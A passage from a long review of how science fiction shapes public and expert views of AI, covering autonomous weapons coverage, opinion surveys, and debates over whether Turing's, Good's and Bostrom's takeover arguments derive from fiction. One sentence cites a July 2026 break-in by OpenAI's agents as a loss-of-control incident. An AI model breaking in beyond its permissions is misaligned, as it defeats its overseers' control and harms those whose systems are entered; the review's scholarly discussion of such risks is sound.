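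Campaigners can fairly credit *The Terminator* with helping them draw attention to autonomous weapons, but they can't expect a famous villain to change what a military power thinks it would lose by signing a treaty.

### Drones, target lists and the robot in the picture

A humanlike robot bears little resemblance to what armies use. The activists cited by ABC News say armed drones that can strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread. Software that helps people choose targets is already in use. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

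In such a case, people have commissioned the software, set its error rate and approved its suggestions, and no machine has rebelled. In the Terminator films, the machines want to kill and no living person gives the order, so viewers never have to ask who is responsible. Bode and colleagues cite other researchers who similarly complain that stories about superintelligent machines distract from everyday uses of AI and hide the people and companies behind them.

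The clearest sign of distraction is in the illustrations. Travers (2026), in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, previewed the November conference and asked what it would mean for civilians and for "algorithmic warfare". The picture at the top is a stock image with the file name "killer-robots-army". More than twelve years after Carpenter noticed Terminators in coverage of the first meeting, an editor still used robots to illustrate an article about algorithms. The choice is understandable, since a list of names on a screen makes a dull photograph.

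It is much harder to show that the Terminator image misled the people working on autonomous weapons. Campaigners at the 2014 meeting were already asking for human control over targeting decisions, which applies to drones as much as to androids. In November 2026 the director of Stop Killer Robots, Nicole van Rooijen, warned specifically about "AI in the targeting cycle", as Løvold reports. The first sentence of the Associated Press story that ABC News carried mentioned drones alongside killer robots. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, although it involved no humanoid robots.

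The public seems to have had more than robot armies in mind. When Bode and colleagues asked Americans what the usual stories left out, important themes in the answers were malfunctions and "malice", meaning AI in the hands of the wrong people. Both apply to drones and targeting software. French respondents worried more about losing control of AI altogether, though many also expected people to misuse it.

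Targeting software got less attention in the Geneva talks than weapons that fire by themselves, but the legal category explains this better than the Terminator films do. The talks were set up to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems. If an officer approves each strike, even after only 20 seconds of review, a government can say that the system is not autonomous and falls outside the talks. *Terminator 2* could make that answer more persuasive, because its disaster begins when people leave the decisions to Skynet. Someone who remembers this may feel safe as long as a person still approves each strike. Nobody has tested whether viewers reason this way. A researcher could show some people a news story with a picture of a Terminator and others the same story with a picture of a drone or a target list, then ask each group what a treaty should cover.

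## What surveys show about science fiction and fear of AI

People fear more from AI than autonomous weapons. Researchers have asked people what they think AI is, what they watch and how they feel about the technology, to find out whether science fiction made the public afraid of AI in general. Most of this research was done before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It no longer shows current opinion, but it is still useful for studying the influence of fiction because participants had little experience of real AI to compare with the films.

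### Eight stories about AI

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 1,078 people online and weighted the answers to represent the UK population. The researchers asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend, and 622 answered. Of these, 42% described computers doing something like thinking, learning or making decisions, which the researchers counted as a plausible definition, and 25% mentioned robots. People who skipped the question may have known less about AI, so the share of the whole public who could define it was probably below 42%.

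Picturing AI as a robot matches one of the conventions of fiction, that AI has a body. Cave and colleagues point out that robotics and AI also overlap in real life, so confusing the two would be understandable even without films. They worry that people who picture a robot will think about machines with guns and overlook biased algorithms.

The researchers then gave everyone a definition of AI and showed them eight short statements about what it might do, four hopes and four matching fears. Cave and Dihal had drawn these from a study of English-language stories about intelligent machines. The table counts people as concerned if they chose one of the three points at the worried end of a ten-point scale.

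| Story | What AI might do | Had heard it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | Make daily life easier by doing more tasks | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | Replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation | Please us so well that we prefer it to people | 20% | 51% | 18% |
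| Dominance | Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising | Let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Immortality | Transform medicine so that we could live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | Enhance our bodies until we are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

More people were concerned about being replaced (obsolescence) or losing human company than about computers becoming more powerful than us (uprising). The first two results overlap because the researchers accidentally included relationships in the obsolescence statement, which they meant to be about work. The uprising statement doesn't mention robots, war or malice, so someone who feared a Terminator and someone who accepted Nick Bostrom's argument about superintelligence could have given the same answer.

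The survey measures reactions to stories, not the effects of fiction. Respondents did not have to say which films they had seen, and the question about whether they had heard each story covered anything "in the media or in conversation", so newspapers counted too.

Some of the results count slightly against fiction as the source of the worry. If hearing a story often made people afraid of it, the best-known stories should have caused the most concern. Across the eight statements, however, there was almost no correlation (about 0.03) between how many people had heard a story and how many it worried. Only a fifth of people had heard that we might come to prefer AI to human company, yet this worried as many people as the most familiar story did. Eight statements are too few to prove much, but people could evidently find an idea alarming without hearing it often.

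People with lower incomes and less education were less likely to know the uprising story (39% against 47%), which surprised Cave and colleagues because tabloids frequently illustrate stories about AI with pictures of the Terminator. When the 622 people described AI in their own words, only 14 mentioned fiction; six named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and two named *The Terminator*. Those numbers are too small to draw conclusions from, and Cave and colleagues suggested asking the public about its sources directly, as others had done with twenty AI researchers.

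### A gap of twelve points

The University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020) reports that 67% of Americans who frequently watched science fiction wanted more done to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who did not watch it. Paul Brewer, who helped run the survey, found this fascinating because science fiction films so often show AI as a menace.

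It would be easy to conclude that science fiction makes people like AI. But the same gap could appear if films changed nobody's mind. Suppose that people differ only in whether they are keen on technology. Of the keen ones, 75% favour developing AI, and of the others, 35% do. Keen people also enjoy science fiction, so they make up 80% of frequent viewers but only 50% of non-viewers. Support in each group is then:

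- Frequent viewers: 0.80 × 75% + 0.20 × 35% = 67%
- Non-viewers: 0.50 × 75% + 0.50 × 35% = 55%

With these invented shares, taste alone produces the whole gap. Viewers could be more favourable even if films had frightened them. If taste alone would have produced a gap of 20 points, and watching science fiction then lowered support among viewers by eight points, a survey would still find viewers 12 points more favourable. Likewise, if a survey finds that viewers are more afraid, taste could explain the difference, even if films had reassured them.

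Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) analysed the same data, from interviews with 1,936 people in March 2020, in more detail in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. They combined answers to three questions, on developing AI, funding research and banning AI altogether, into a score from 0 (strongly opposed) to 4 (strongly in favour). They then used regression, which estimates how strongly two things are related among people who are otherwise similar. The analysis accounted for age, sex, education, income, politics, religion, reliance on technology, respect for scientists and how often people followed technology news.

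After these adjustments, viewing no longer clearly predicted support for AI. Each step up a four-step viewing scale was associated with a 0.04-point increase in support, which could easily be chance. Women scored 0.21 points lower than similar men, so if men also watch more science fiction, some of the original gap comes from the difference between men and women.

The researchers interviewed 1,205 of the same people again in September to check whether watching more science fiction in March was followed by a change in attitude. More frequent viewers had shifted very slightly in favour of AI, by 0.02 points for each step up in viewing frequency. The difference between the least and most frequent viewers was 0.06 points, with a margin of error from roughly −0.12 to +0.24. Six months of watching science fiction therefore had no large average effect in either direction.

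This is better evidence than the twelve-point gap, but it doesn't rule out influence from films. Most adults had already been watching such films for decades, and half a year of data can't show the effect of that earlier viewing. The adjustments could also hide some influence. If a film gets someone interested in technology news, and the news then makes that person more favourable, adjusting for news exposure removes part of the film's effect.

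More seriously, the survey asked about "science fiction shows and movies" as a single category, so a person who watches *Star Trek* every night gets the same score as one who watches *The Terminator*. If one series reassures people and another frightens them, the two effects could average to zero.

Brewer and colleagues found hints that the effect of watching science fiction may depend on whether people also follow technology news or talk about technology. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the predicted score was 2.89 for regular science fiction viewers and 2.30 for non-viewers. Among regular science fiction viewers, it was 2.65 for those who never talked about technology and 1.77 for those who often did. The researchers suggest that the mostly positive news made friendly fictional AIs seem more plausible, while people who talked about technology dwelt on the frightening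 ones. They recorded no conversations, so this is a guess. Together these patterns explained less than 1% of the variation in scores.

The most direct evidence of how films affect what people associate with AI comes from an open question in the March survey about the first thing that came to mind when they thought of AI. About 29% mentioned robots and 11% mentioned science fiction, including 35 people who named the Terminator or Skynet. About 13% described AI as dangerous or out of control, but only 56 of the 1,936 respondents mentioned a takeover or the end of the world. Frequent viewers were more likely to mention science fiction, but no more likely to describe AI as dangerous. People who mentioned science fiction were no less supportive of AI than others.

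### Technologies that exist only in stories

If fiction shapes opinion most where people have no experience, its influence should be easiest to see with technologies nobody has built. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about two of these, uploading a human mind to a computer and terraforming (making another planet habitable for people).

People who watched more science fiction were more in favour of mind uploading and terraforming. Allowing for age, education, religion and other differences, the most frequent viewers scored about 0.9 points higher than the least frequent on a five-point scale of support for mind uploading, and about 0.5 points higher for terraforming. They were also somewhat more likely to expect terraforming to happen, but not more likely to expect mind uploading.

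The result for mind uploading is surprising because some of its best-known portrayals are horrible. In one episode of the series *Black Mirror*, a man keeps copies of people's minds as prisoners and servants, and in another a copied mind is electrocuted repeatedly, but in a third, "San Junipero", two dead lovers live on together in a simulated town. If viewers simply absorbed warnings, regular viewers should have been more wary. One explanation is that even a frightening story makes a technology vivid and exciting, as *Jurassic Park* may have done for reviving extinct animals.

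Taste is again the obvious alternative explanation. The researchers interviewed everyone only once, so they could not tell whether watching came before approval. Few people can have gone to the cinema because they held strong views on terraforming, but a general love of futuristic ideas could lead to both watching and approval.

In a 2022 American survey on AI image generators, people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI art but also more likely to say that the software steals jobs and styles from artists. They may have more opinions about technology, both good and bad, than other people. That would also help explain why Young and Carpenter found heavy viewers more opposed to autonomous weapons, since someone can welcome AI in general and still not want it to choose whom to kill.

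### People who find the films realistic

How much science fiction people watch may matter less than how much of it they believe. Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), after holding focus groups with students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin. They asked where people got their information about AI and whether films, series and games portrayed it realistically, but did not measure how often people watched.

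People who got their information from entertainment were no more likely than others to think that AI could take over the world. They were more likely to think it could replace human jobs or carry out surveillance, but so were people who got their information from the news. Most people used more than one source, so the groups overlapped heavily.

Beliefs about realism produced clearer differences. These percentages come from Nader and colleagues' published counts. The last two rows exclude people who gave neutral answers about relationships or the future.

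| Belief about real AI | People who found portrayals realistic | People who found them unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| It could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| It could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| It could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| I could feel affection for one | 42% | 15% |
| I am optimistic about its future | 83% | 64% |

Nader and colleagues report that people who found the portrayals of AI realistic were 1.3 times more likely to believe in an AI takeover than people who found them unrealistic. That figure is an odds ratio, and the actual difference is five percentage points. The two groups total 630 people, which is too few to clearly distinguish a gap of that size from chance. The paper's low p-value probably comes from a test that also included the many people with no opinion about realism.

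The rest of the table partly supports the view that fiction makes people afraid of the wrong thing. People who trusted the portrayals thought more about romance with machines and less about jobs and surveillance, which several critics consider more pressing problems. Nader and colleagues suggest that romance and killer robots make good stories, while economic and privacy worries suit the news better.

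But people may believe or disbelieve the films because of what they already think about AI. Someone who already thinks AI is mainly a surveillance tool will find a film about a lovable android unrealistic. The table also contradicts the simplest complaint about Hollywood, that its films make people afraid of AI, because people who trusted its portrayals were much more optimistic about AI than people who didn't.

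Viewers also found some portrayals of AI more realistic than others. More than half found the AI realistic in *Black Mirror*, *I, Robot* and *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his operating system. Just 35% said the same of the *Terminator* films, and 49% called them unrealistic. After watching clips of Skynet, one focus group member thought a doomsday was possible but would look nothing like the ones on screen. This person expected an AI that was brilliant in one way and extremely stupid in another to destroy the world by accident while optimising some product. That is close to Bostrom's account of a badly programmed superintelligence.

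Nader and colleagues also describe a local political dispute in which people cited the *Black Mirror* episode "Metalhead". The New York police acquired a robot dog in 2020, and residents noticed how much it resembled the machines that hunt people in the episode. City Council members made the same comparison when they objected to the robot, and the contract ended in April 2021. This looks like an enabling effect, though the episode was hardly their only reason to object to a police robot that could watch people.

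### Showing people Skynet

An experiment can separate the influence of science fiction from people's taste for it, because the researchers decide who sees what. For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) ran one within a nationally representative online survey. Some people read a text presenting AI as a source of social progress, and others read one presenting it as a Pandora's box whose dangers can't be put back. People also saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film AIs, or no pictures. All then answered questions about developing, funding and banning AI.

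People who read the text about progress supported AI more than people who read the one about Pandora's box. The pictures did not change opinion on their own, even though the menacing ones included Skynet and Ultron, the robot villain of an *Avengers* film. In their later paper, Brewer and colleagues add that support in this experiment was lowest among people who got the Pandora's box text with the menacing pictures, and highest among those who got the progress text with friendly ones.

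A famous villain may therefore strengthen an argument that someone is already making, but have little effect on its own. If so, a picture of the Terminator might do little harm beside a neutral news report and more beside an alarming one.

However, a still photograph is a weak substitute for a film. It has no plot, so viewers can't learn from it that the machine always loses or that a hero will arrive in time. The photograph was also only a reminder for anyone who already knew Skynet, as was Young and Carpenter's list of films.

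In another study, engineering students in India watched science fiction films and read an article about people and robots. Of 128 students, 77% thought machines would fundamentally transform the world by 2030, and nearly half considered a technological takeover realistic. Pintér (2026) reports these results in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research on the social effects of fictional AI and robots, and points out that nobody knows what the students believed beforehand. Without an earlier measurement, or a similar group who watched something else, these figures cannot show that the films changed the students' views.

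### Whether these studies are typical

The surveys above are few and mostly American, so they may not represent the wider research. In a review of work published in English up to 2025, Pintér concludes that science fiction gives the public a shared frame of reference for AI, but that its effects are complex and depend heavily on context. The survey results are consistent with this conclusion.

The main result on the other side comes from Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee, who analysed a representative survey of 1,541 Americans from 2015. People who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, and the link was moderately strong even after they allowed for differences such as age and sex. About 26% of Americans reported moderate or high fear.

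A love of technology doesn't easily explain Liang and Lee's result, because it should make viewers less afraid. Instead, people who are already nervous about machines may enjoy stories that take their fears seriously. The two American surveys also covered different attitudes. A person can be afraid of autonomous robots and still want the government to pay for AI research, perhaps to make the robots safer. Liang and Lee interviewed people only once, whereas Brewer and colleagues could look for change over time.

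In an Italian survey that Pintér also describes, people born between 1997 and 2003 were considerably more afraid of AI than older people. The researchers partly blamed dark series and films such as *Black Mirror*, *Westworld* and *Ex Machina*. The age difference is weak evidence for that explanation, because young people differ from older people in many other ways, including how long they expect to compete with machines for work.

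Emma Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger ran 20 focus groups in Britain on genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology, and interviewed 45 of the participants again. People often brought up science fiction, but frequently as a joke, a criticism or a quick way of expressing a view they already held. Kitzinger later argued that some scientists use science fiction as an alibi, since blaming films for the public's fears lets experts dismiss those fears without answering them. Lord Suri's complaint to the House of Lords about *The Terminator* is a fair example.

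In a study by Bingaman and colleagues, positive and negative texts about AI changed people's opinions, but film pictures alone did not. Pintér's review overstates this result when it concludes that films could fundamentally affect whether the public accepts AI. Other reviewers have gone further and concluded that negative portrayals significantly increase fear and make people less willing to accept AI. Most of the studies measure only an association, and Pintér found few experiments and no research that followed people over the long term.

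The missing long-term study would take years to run but would not be difficult to design. Researchers could interview teenagers before they had seen much science fiction, record the titles they watched, and measure their fears every year into adulthood. They can no longer do this with people who know AI only from stories, because today's teenagers can talk to real AI.

### Fears after ChatGPT

*Does “distance lend enchantment”?* describes three American focus groups about deepfakes (faked images, voices or videos of real people). The most salient example of AI in all three was a real system, ChatGPT. One participant compared its writing to that of "a high school senior". Most participants saw both good and bad in AI, and all three groups knew at least something about algorithmic bias.

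*Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* reports what patients and members of the public thought about AI in medicine. One person recalled probably first hearing of AI from Arnold Schwarzenegger's films, which had made it seem to belong to "a fantasy world". For this person, the films' effect was closer to making AI hard to take seriously than to causing panic.

Fear of AI has so far not faded, even though people can now use AI themselves. It should have faded if it came mainly from films that people had nothing to compare with. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* compares American opinion in 2024 and 2025. People viewed AI science and scientists more negatively than science in general or climate science, and their views did not improve over the year, although more of them had started using AI. Their strongest concern was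 that AI would have unintended consequences.

In a June 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, half of American adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and only a tenth were more excited. That concern is too broad to match any particular story, since it could be about a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, a labour market with fewer jobs or the end of humanity. When Pew asked people who rated the risks to society as high to explain why, they most often said that AI would weaken human skills and relationships. In the British survey six years earlier, the fears that worried most people also concerned being replaced and losing human company, which few films about robot wars deal with.

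The persistence of these fears doesn't rule out the influence of fiction. A person may interpret a chatbot's strange answer through a film they saw years before, and a year is a short time to change a settled opinion. News coverage has also focused more on the dangers of AI, which could have offset any drop in fear from familiarity. But direct experience, such as watching a program do part of one's job in seconds, gives people a new reason to worry that doesn't depend on stories.

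AI experts see less risk and more benefit in AI than the public does. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts. Each participant rated 15 of 71 short descriptions of what AI might do, from creating jobs to considering humans a threat. The two groups differed noticeably over AI deciding legal cases and making political decisions, but less over medical diagnosis and criminal use.

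This result supports several other explanations for the public's extra worry at least as well as it supports blaming films. People who build AI have careers that depend on its success, while other people may expect to be harmed more by it. The disagreement over courts and politics is also about who should hold power, which is partly a question of values that technical knowledge can't settle.

The experts also thought the developments on the list were more likely to happen than the public did. The public was therefore more worried about AI but expected less of it. Decades of stories about androids who can't understand jokes and computers that wait for orders might have taught people to expect little. People might also expect little because they don't work on AI and haven't followed how quickly it is improving.

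## Whether expert arguments about AI risk came from fiction

AI experts read novels and watch films too, so stories could have shaped their warnings as well as the public's fears. Some critics go further and argue that the central warning, about machines that outthink people and escape their control, came from fiction. They can point to two founders of the field. Alan Turing cited a Victorian satire when he predicted that machines would take control, and in a famous 1965 paper on superintelligence, the statistician I. J. Good recommended taking science fiction seriously.

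### What Turing and Good wrote

Turing's remark comes from "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", a talk he gave for BBC radio in about 1951. He assumed for the sake of argument that people could build intelligent machines and considered what would follow. He expected machine thinking to "outstrip our feeble powers" soon after it started. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'".

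Turing mentioned Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* only after giving his own reasons for expecting machines to take control. The danger in the novel is growing dependence on machines, so he was pointing his listeners to a slow loss of control rather than a robot war.

Turing also made the prediction without relying on Butler. In a broadcast on May 15, 1951, he said that a machine able to think might think better than people, "and then where should we be?" People might keep such machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but he thought they would still feel humbled as a species. He expected the danger to arrive within a thousand years, if it came at all.

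*Erewhon* may have influenced Turing much earlier. His mother wrote in her biography of him that he was particularly fond of it in his late teens, and that it "possibly" set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. This is a parent's guess, published in 1959, after his death, but it makes his case look a little like Vinge's, in that a story may have raised the question and he then gave reasons of his own.

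*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is even less like a horror story. It opens with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Good wanted people to build one, and he spent much of the paper on a theory of how the brain works because he expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuits.

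I. J. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He found it curious that "this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction". He was complaining that scientists had left an important problem to novelists, and he did not cite a story as evidence that the machine would be dangerous.

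Good had raised the danger six years earlier, in a 1959 report that Muehlhauser (2012) includes in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk. Good wrote that a capable enough machine could design a better one, which would start an "explosion". The result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on what the machines did, so he thought people should give them the aim of serving humans. According to the writer James Barrat, Good became gloomier with age and suspected by 1998 that "survival" in the 1965 paper's opening sentence should read "extinction".

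### Good's argument without the story

A critic who wants to show that the argument depends on fiction has to find the step that needs it.

| Step in Good's argument | What supports it | Role of fiction |
|---|---|---|
| People will build a machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity | Progress in computing and brain science | None |
| Designing machines is an intellectual activity | The meaning of the words | None |
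| The machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind | The two steps above, if each improvement makes further large ones possible | Stories had described something similar, but Good does not rely on them |
| People need make no further inventions, provided the machine helps them control it | People could not count on outwitting a mind so far ahead of them | Good says that science fiction writers had noticed the control problem |

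In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) puts the argument into a stricter form. He distinguishes human-level AI, AI more intelligent than any human, and superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. He then argues that people will build human-level AI, that AI above the human level will follow soon after, and that superintelligence will follow soon after that. All three premises hold only if nothing prevents machines or people from using their abilities, as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research could.

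Chalmers thinks stating the argument formally is useful because opponents can see what they have to deny. They might deny that human engineers can reproduce what a brain does, or that "intelligence" is a single quantity that can be compared between systems. Someone who only points out that Butler wrote a novel has not denied any of the premises.

In a footnote, Chalmers names a fictional precursor, John W. Campbell's story "The Last Evolution" (1932), in which machines build ever better machines. Campbell was the editor who later told Vinge that nobody could write a superhuman character. His own story was about the process that leads to such a character, which is much easier to write about.

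A story could make the third step seem better supported than it is. Good's reasoning supports the claim that each machine could design a better one, but not any claim about how much better. If every generation is 10% more capable than the last, then after 50 generations the machines are about 117 times as capable as the first. If the first improvement is 10% and each later one is half the size of the one before, every machine still designs a better one, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. A novelist can write that the improvements kept coming, and a reader who knows that plot may not notice that the argument needs evidence about their size.

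Mathematical arguments can also be exaggerated. Chalmers describes a related argument about speed from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. If designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and the designers are themselves computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months. Adding 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on gives four years, by which time speed would be infinite. Chalmers notes that physics rules this out, but he thinks human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limit.

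Chalmers concludes only that superintelligence will exist, not that it will be dangerous. He lists an end to poverty among the possible results, as well as an end to the human race. A prediction of disaster needs two more premises: that the machine would pursue something incompatible with human life, and that people could not stop it. Fiction can assume the first without argument because a thriller needs a villain, but researchers have to defend it. Nick Bostrom tried to do so with the example of a machine that takes over the solar system to solve a mathematical problem.

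### Fiction presented as science

The literary scholar Teresa Heffernan argues most fully that expert arguments about AI risk came from fiction. Her paper *Orga is not Mecha* (2023) starts from the May 2023 open letter in which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman and many others compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. She traces the idea back to Turing and Good, and writes that the source of their speculations "is fiction not science".

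Heffernan traces the error to a joke in Butler's *Erewhon*. She thinks Turing, whom she calls overly literal, took it as a prediction. Butler's Erewhonians argue for years over whether to spare a kind of mangle, a hand-cranked device for wringing out washing. In a later preface, Butler called the debate about machines a "specious misuse of analogy", because he was knowingly applying Darwin's theory to things that do not evolve.

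She then follows the idea through the extropians, a small movement that hoped to overcome death with technology. Their institute had about 300 members in 1994. Bostrom broke away from them in 1998 and founded an institute at Oxford in 2005. Money from technology billionaires helped it and similar institutes make the subject respectable.

Heffernan is right that both men mentioned fiction, but her history of Butler's joke is too simple. In *Unconscious Memory* (1880), Butler recalled seriously asking himself why machines shouldn't eventually become as complicated as people, and complicated enough to count as living. Scholars also disagree about how literally Turing meant his prediction. The philosopher Jack Copeland dismissed it in 2004 as "comic-strip stuff", while others read it as satire aimed at intellectuals who feared that a machine would take their jobs. If Turing was joking too, he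 did not misread Butler, but later researchers should be careful about citing Turing's prediction as a serious one.

Influence has also run from experts to fiction. Heffernan describes a cycle in which Stanley Kubrick consulted computer scientists for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and the film then shaped research. Good was one of Kubrick's advisers, and his paper had come out three years before the film. A researcher who worries about a machine like HAL 9000 may have taken from the film an idea that began with an expert.

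Heffernan's explanation of why people believe the warnings is harder to assess. She calls the fear of rogue machines an unconscious defence that lets the AI industry avoid admitting the damage it does to society and the environment. She offers no evidence from the people concerned, and the theory is hard to test because anyone who denied the motive might be unaware of it. People can also worry about rogue machines and this damage at the same time.

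Her comparison with climate science is more useful. Climate researchers have measured emissions, temperatures and lost species for decades, while she writes that in AI "fiction often stands in place of any proof". At the time, people who warned about loss of control could cite few real incidents. They can cite more now, including the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but nobody can check a forecast about superintelligence against earlier superintelligences. That is a good reason to be very uncertain about the risk, but not to treat it as zero.

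The artist and researcher Dejan Grba allows fiction a small role. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, accepts that stories about AI can provide metaphors for thought experiments, but not "valid foresights", because writers shape them as drama for a popular audience. He also worries that beloved stories make certain ideas seem established whether or not they are sound, and crowd out alternatives. (He has a low opinion of the genre's prose, too, and calls much of it kitschy and verbose.)

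Most of Grba's specific objections to AI risk research have nothing to do with fiction. He complains that researchers who want to align AI with "human values" treat those values as shared, when people have conflicting interests and unequal power. This is a serious objection to a plan for safety, but an uncontrolled machine would be no less dangerous if he is right. He even finds it plausible that engineers could irreversibly hand critical tasks to powerful AI without adequate means of control.

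Grba is less fair to Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that a machine with a fixed goal might seek power because power helps with almost any goal, including a dull one. Grba objects that there is no reason to think such software would adopt domination as its "ultimate purpose", but Bostrom's argument doesn't require that. Grba also says that Bostrom does not explain how a superintelligence would emerge, but the book has a chapter on possible routes, including brain emulation. A critic can still find Bostrom's account unconvincing, but would need to say which route fails.

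People who want less regulation also trace the fear of AI to fiction. Technology Liberation Front's *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022) argues that persistent dystopian fiction makes heavy-handed rules based on hypothetical worst cases more likely and distracts people from more immediate problems. An American law journal article similarly argues that stories about murderous machines encourage audiences to see AI negatively, and advises officials to account for this distortion before they decide on a pause, a moratorium or a licensing agency.

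The advice is hard to follow. Surveys of film viewers have not found a consistent effect on fear of AI, so an official would not know how much to adjust for the influence of films, or in which direction, because films in which people always win could also make the public too relaxed. The article's other arguments are easier to use because they don't depend on the influence of films. The article warns that governments may find a moratorium hard to lift, because people tend to prefer existing arrangements, and that licences could reduce competition.

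Heffernan and Technology Liberation Front agree that fiction distorted the debate, but they disagree about almost everything that should follow from that. Heffernan wants people to hold the AI industry responsible for its damage, while Technology Liberation Front calls for governments to leave the industry freer.

### What an idea's origin can show

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS, is an extreme example. It declares that the question about people who warn of existential danger is "not whether they are right, since they are not", and then discusses why they say such things. One explanation it offers is that the real threat of nuclear war taught people to imagine other catastrophes. That might explain why people give these warnings, but the commentary has not shown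 that the warnings are wrong.

The commentary does mention a poor record of prediction, listing the population bomb, peak oil, an energy crisis and a zombie apocalypse among catastrophes that never happened. The world did have energy crises in the 1970s, but failed warnings are still a fair reason for caution about new ones. The record is less informative about extinction than about smaller disasters, because people can only look back on extinction warnings if extinction hasn't happened. Every past extinction warning must therefore have been false, premature or successful in preventing the disaster.

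The search for dangerous asteroids shows how little a connection to fiction can matter. In *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973), Arthur C. Clarke described a system called Spaceguard that people build after an asteroid destroys part of Italy. A 1992 NASA report used the name for a proposed survey of the sky, and astronomers have since found most of the large asteroids that pass near Earth. They could justify the search with evidence from craters and telescope observations.

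AI researchers have no record of past disasters comparable to the craters that asteroid researchers can count, so the origin of their ideas matters more. Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, argues that experts and the public both rely on the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. History contains few examples of a new technology threatening everyone, so people are as likely to think of a fictional one. Even experts who avoid repeating a film's plot can spend their time on the danger it made vivid.

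Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument about fictional evidence supports this counter-reply. If people first considered a danger because of a novel, careful reasoning afterwards can show that the danger is possible, but not that it deserved attention ahead of all the dangers nobody wrote about. Grba cites a related complaint by the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp that scholars of existential risk favour AI over catastrophes for which there is much more data.

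Bostrom's 2002 list of ways humanity might suddenly end ranked nuclear war second, above badly programmed superintelligence, which is some evidence that he did not simply put the newest machine at the top. But he ranked third the possibility that humanity lives in a computer simulation that someone shuts down, and the list appeared three years after *The Matrix* came out. He had a philosophical argument for taking simulations seriously, and the timing may be a coincidence, but a sceptic could understandably suspect that films influenced what he included.

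The origins of experts' views also matter when they estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Other people can check the steps of Good's argument, but an expert's estimate of 10% partly reflects intuition. Nobody, including the expert, can say how much of it comes from argument and how much from fiction they encountered when young. Bostrom's warning about good-story bias applies to such estimates, and equally to those of experts who say 0.1% because the scenario sounds like a film.

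### Pictures that institutions act on

Scholars of science and society study more broadly how shared pictures of the future affect policy. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for these pictures in 2009, when they compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented the state as keeping a dangerous technology under control, while South Korean officials presented nuclear power as a means of national development.

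Jasanoff later defined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people believe science and technology can bring about. Even a widely read novel does not meet this definition by itself. *Dune* would become part of an imaginary only if a government or other organisation began to plan and spend money based on its picture of the future. The computer from *Star Trek* came closer, because staff at Amazon and Google used it to explain what they were building.

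In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) applied the idea to AI risk by comparing three manifesto-like texts on four dimensions. Each text represented a different group. *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, represented people who worry about extinction. A 2023 manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen represented accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. The 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represented critics of present-day harms such as surveillance and bias.

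| Dimension | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Superintelligence destroys humanity unless governments act | Technology brings growing abundance | Communities shape technology and refuse harmful systems |
| Social order and values | Survival comes first, and AI laboratories are not serious enough about it | Markets reward people who build things, and regulators get in their way | Marginalised people share power and get paid for taking part in research |
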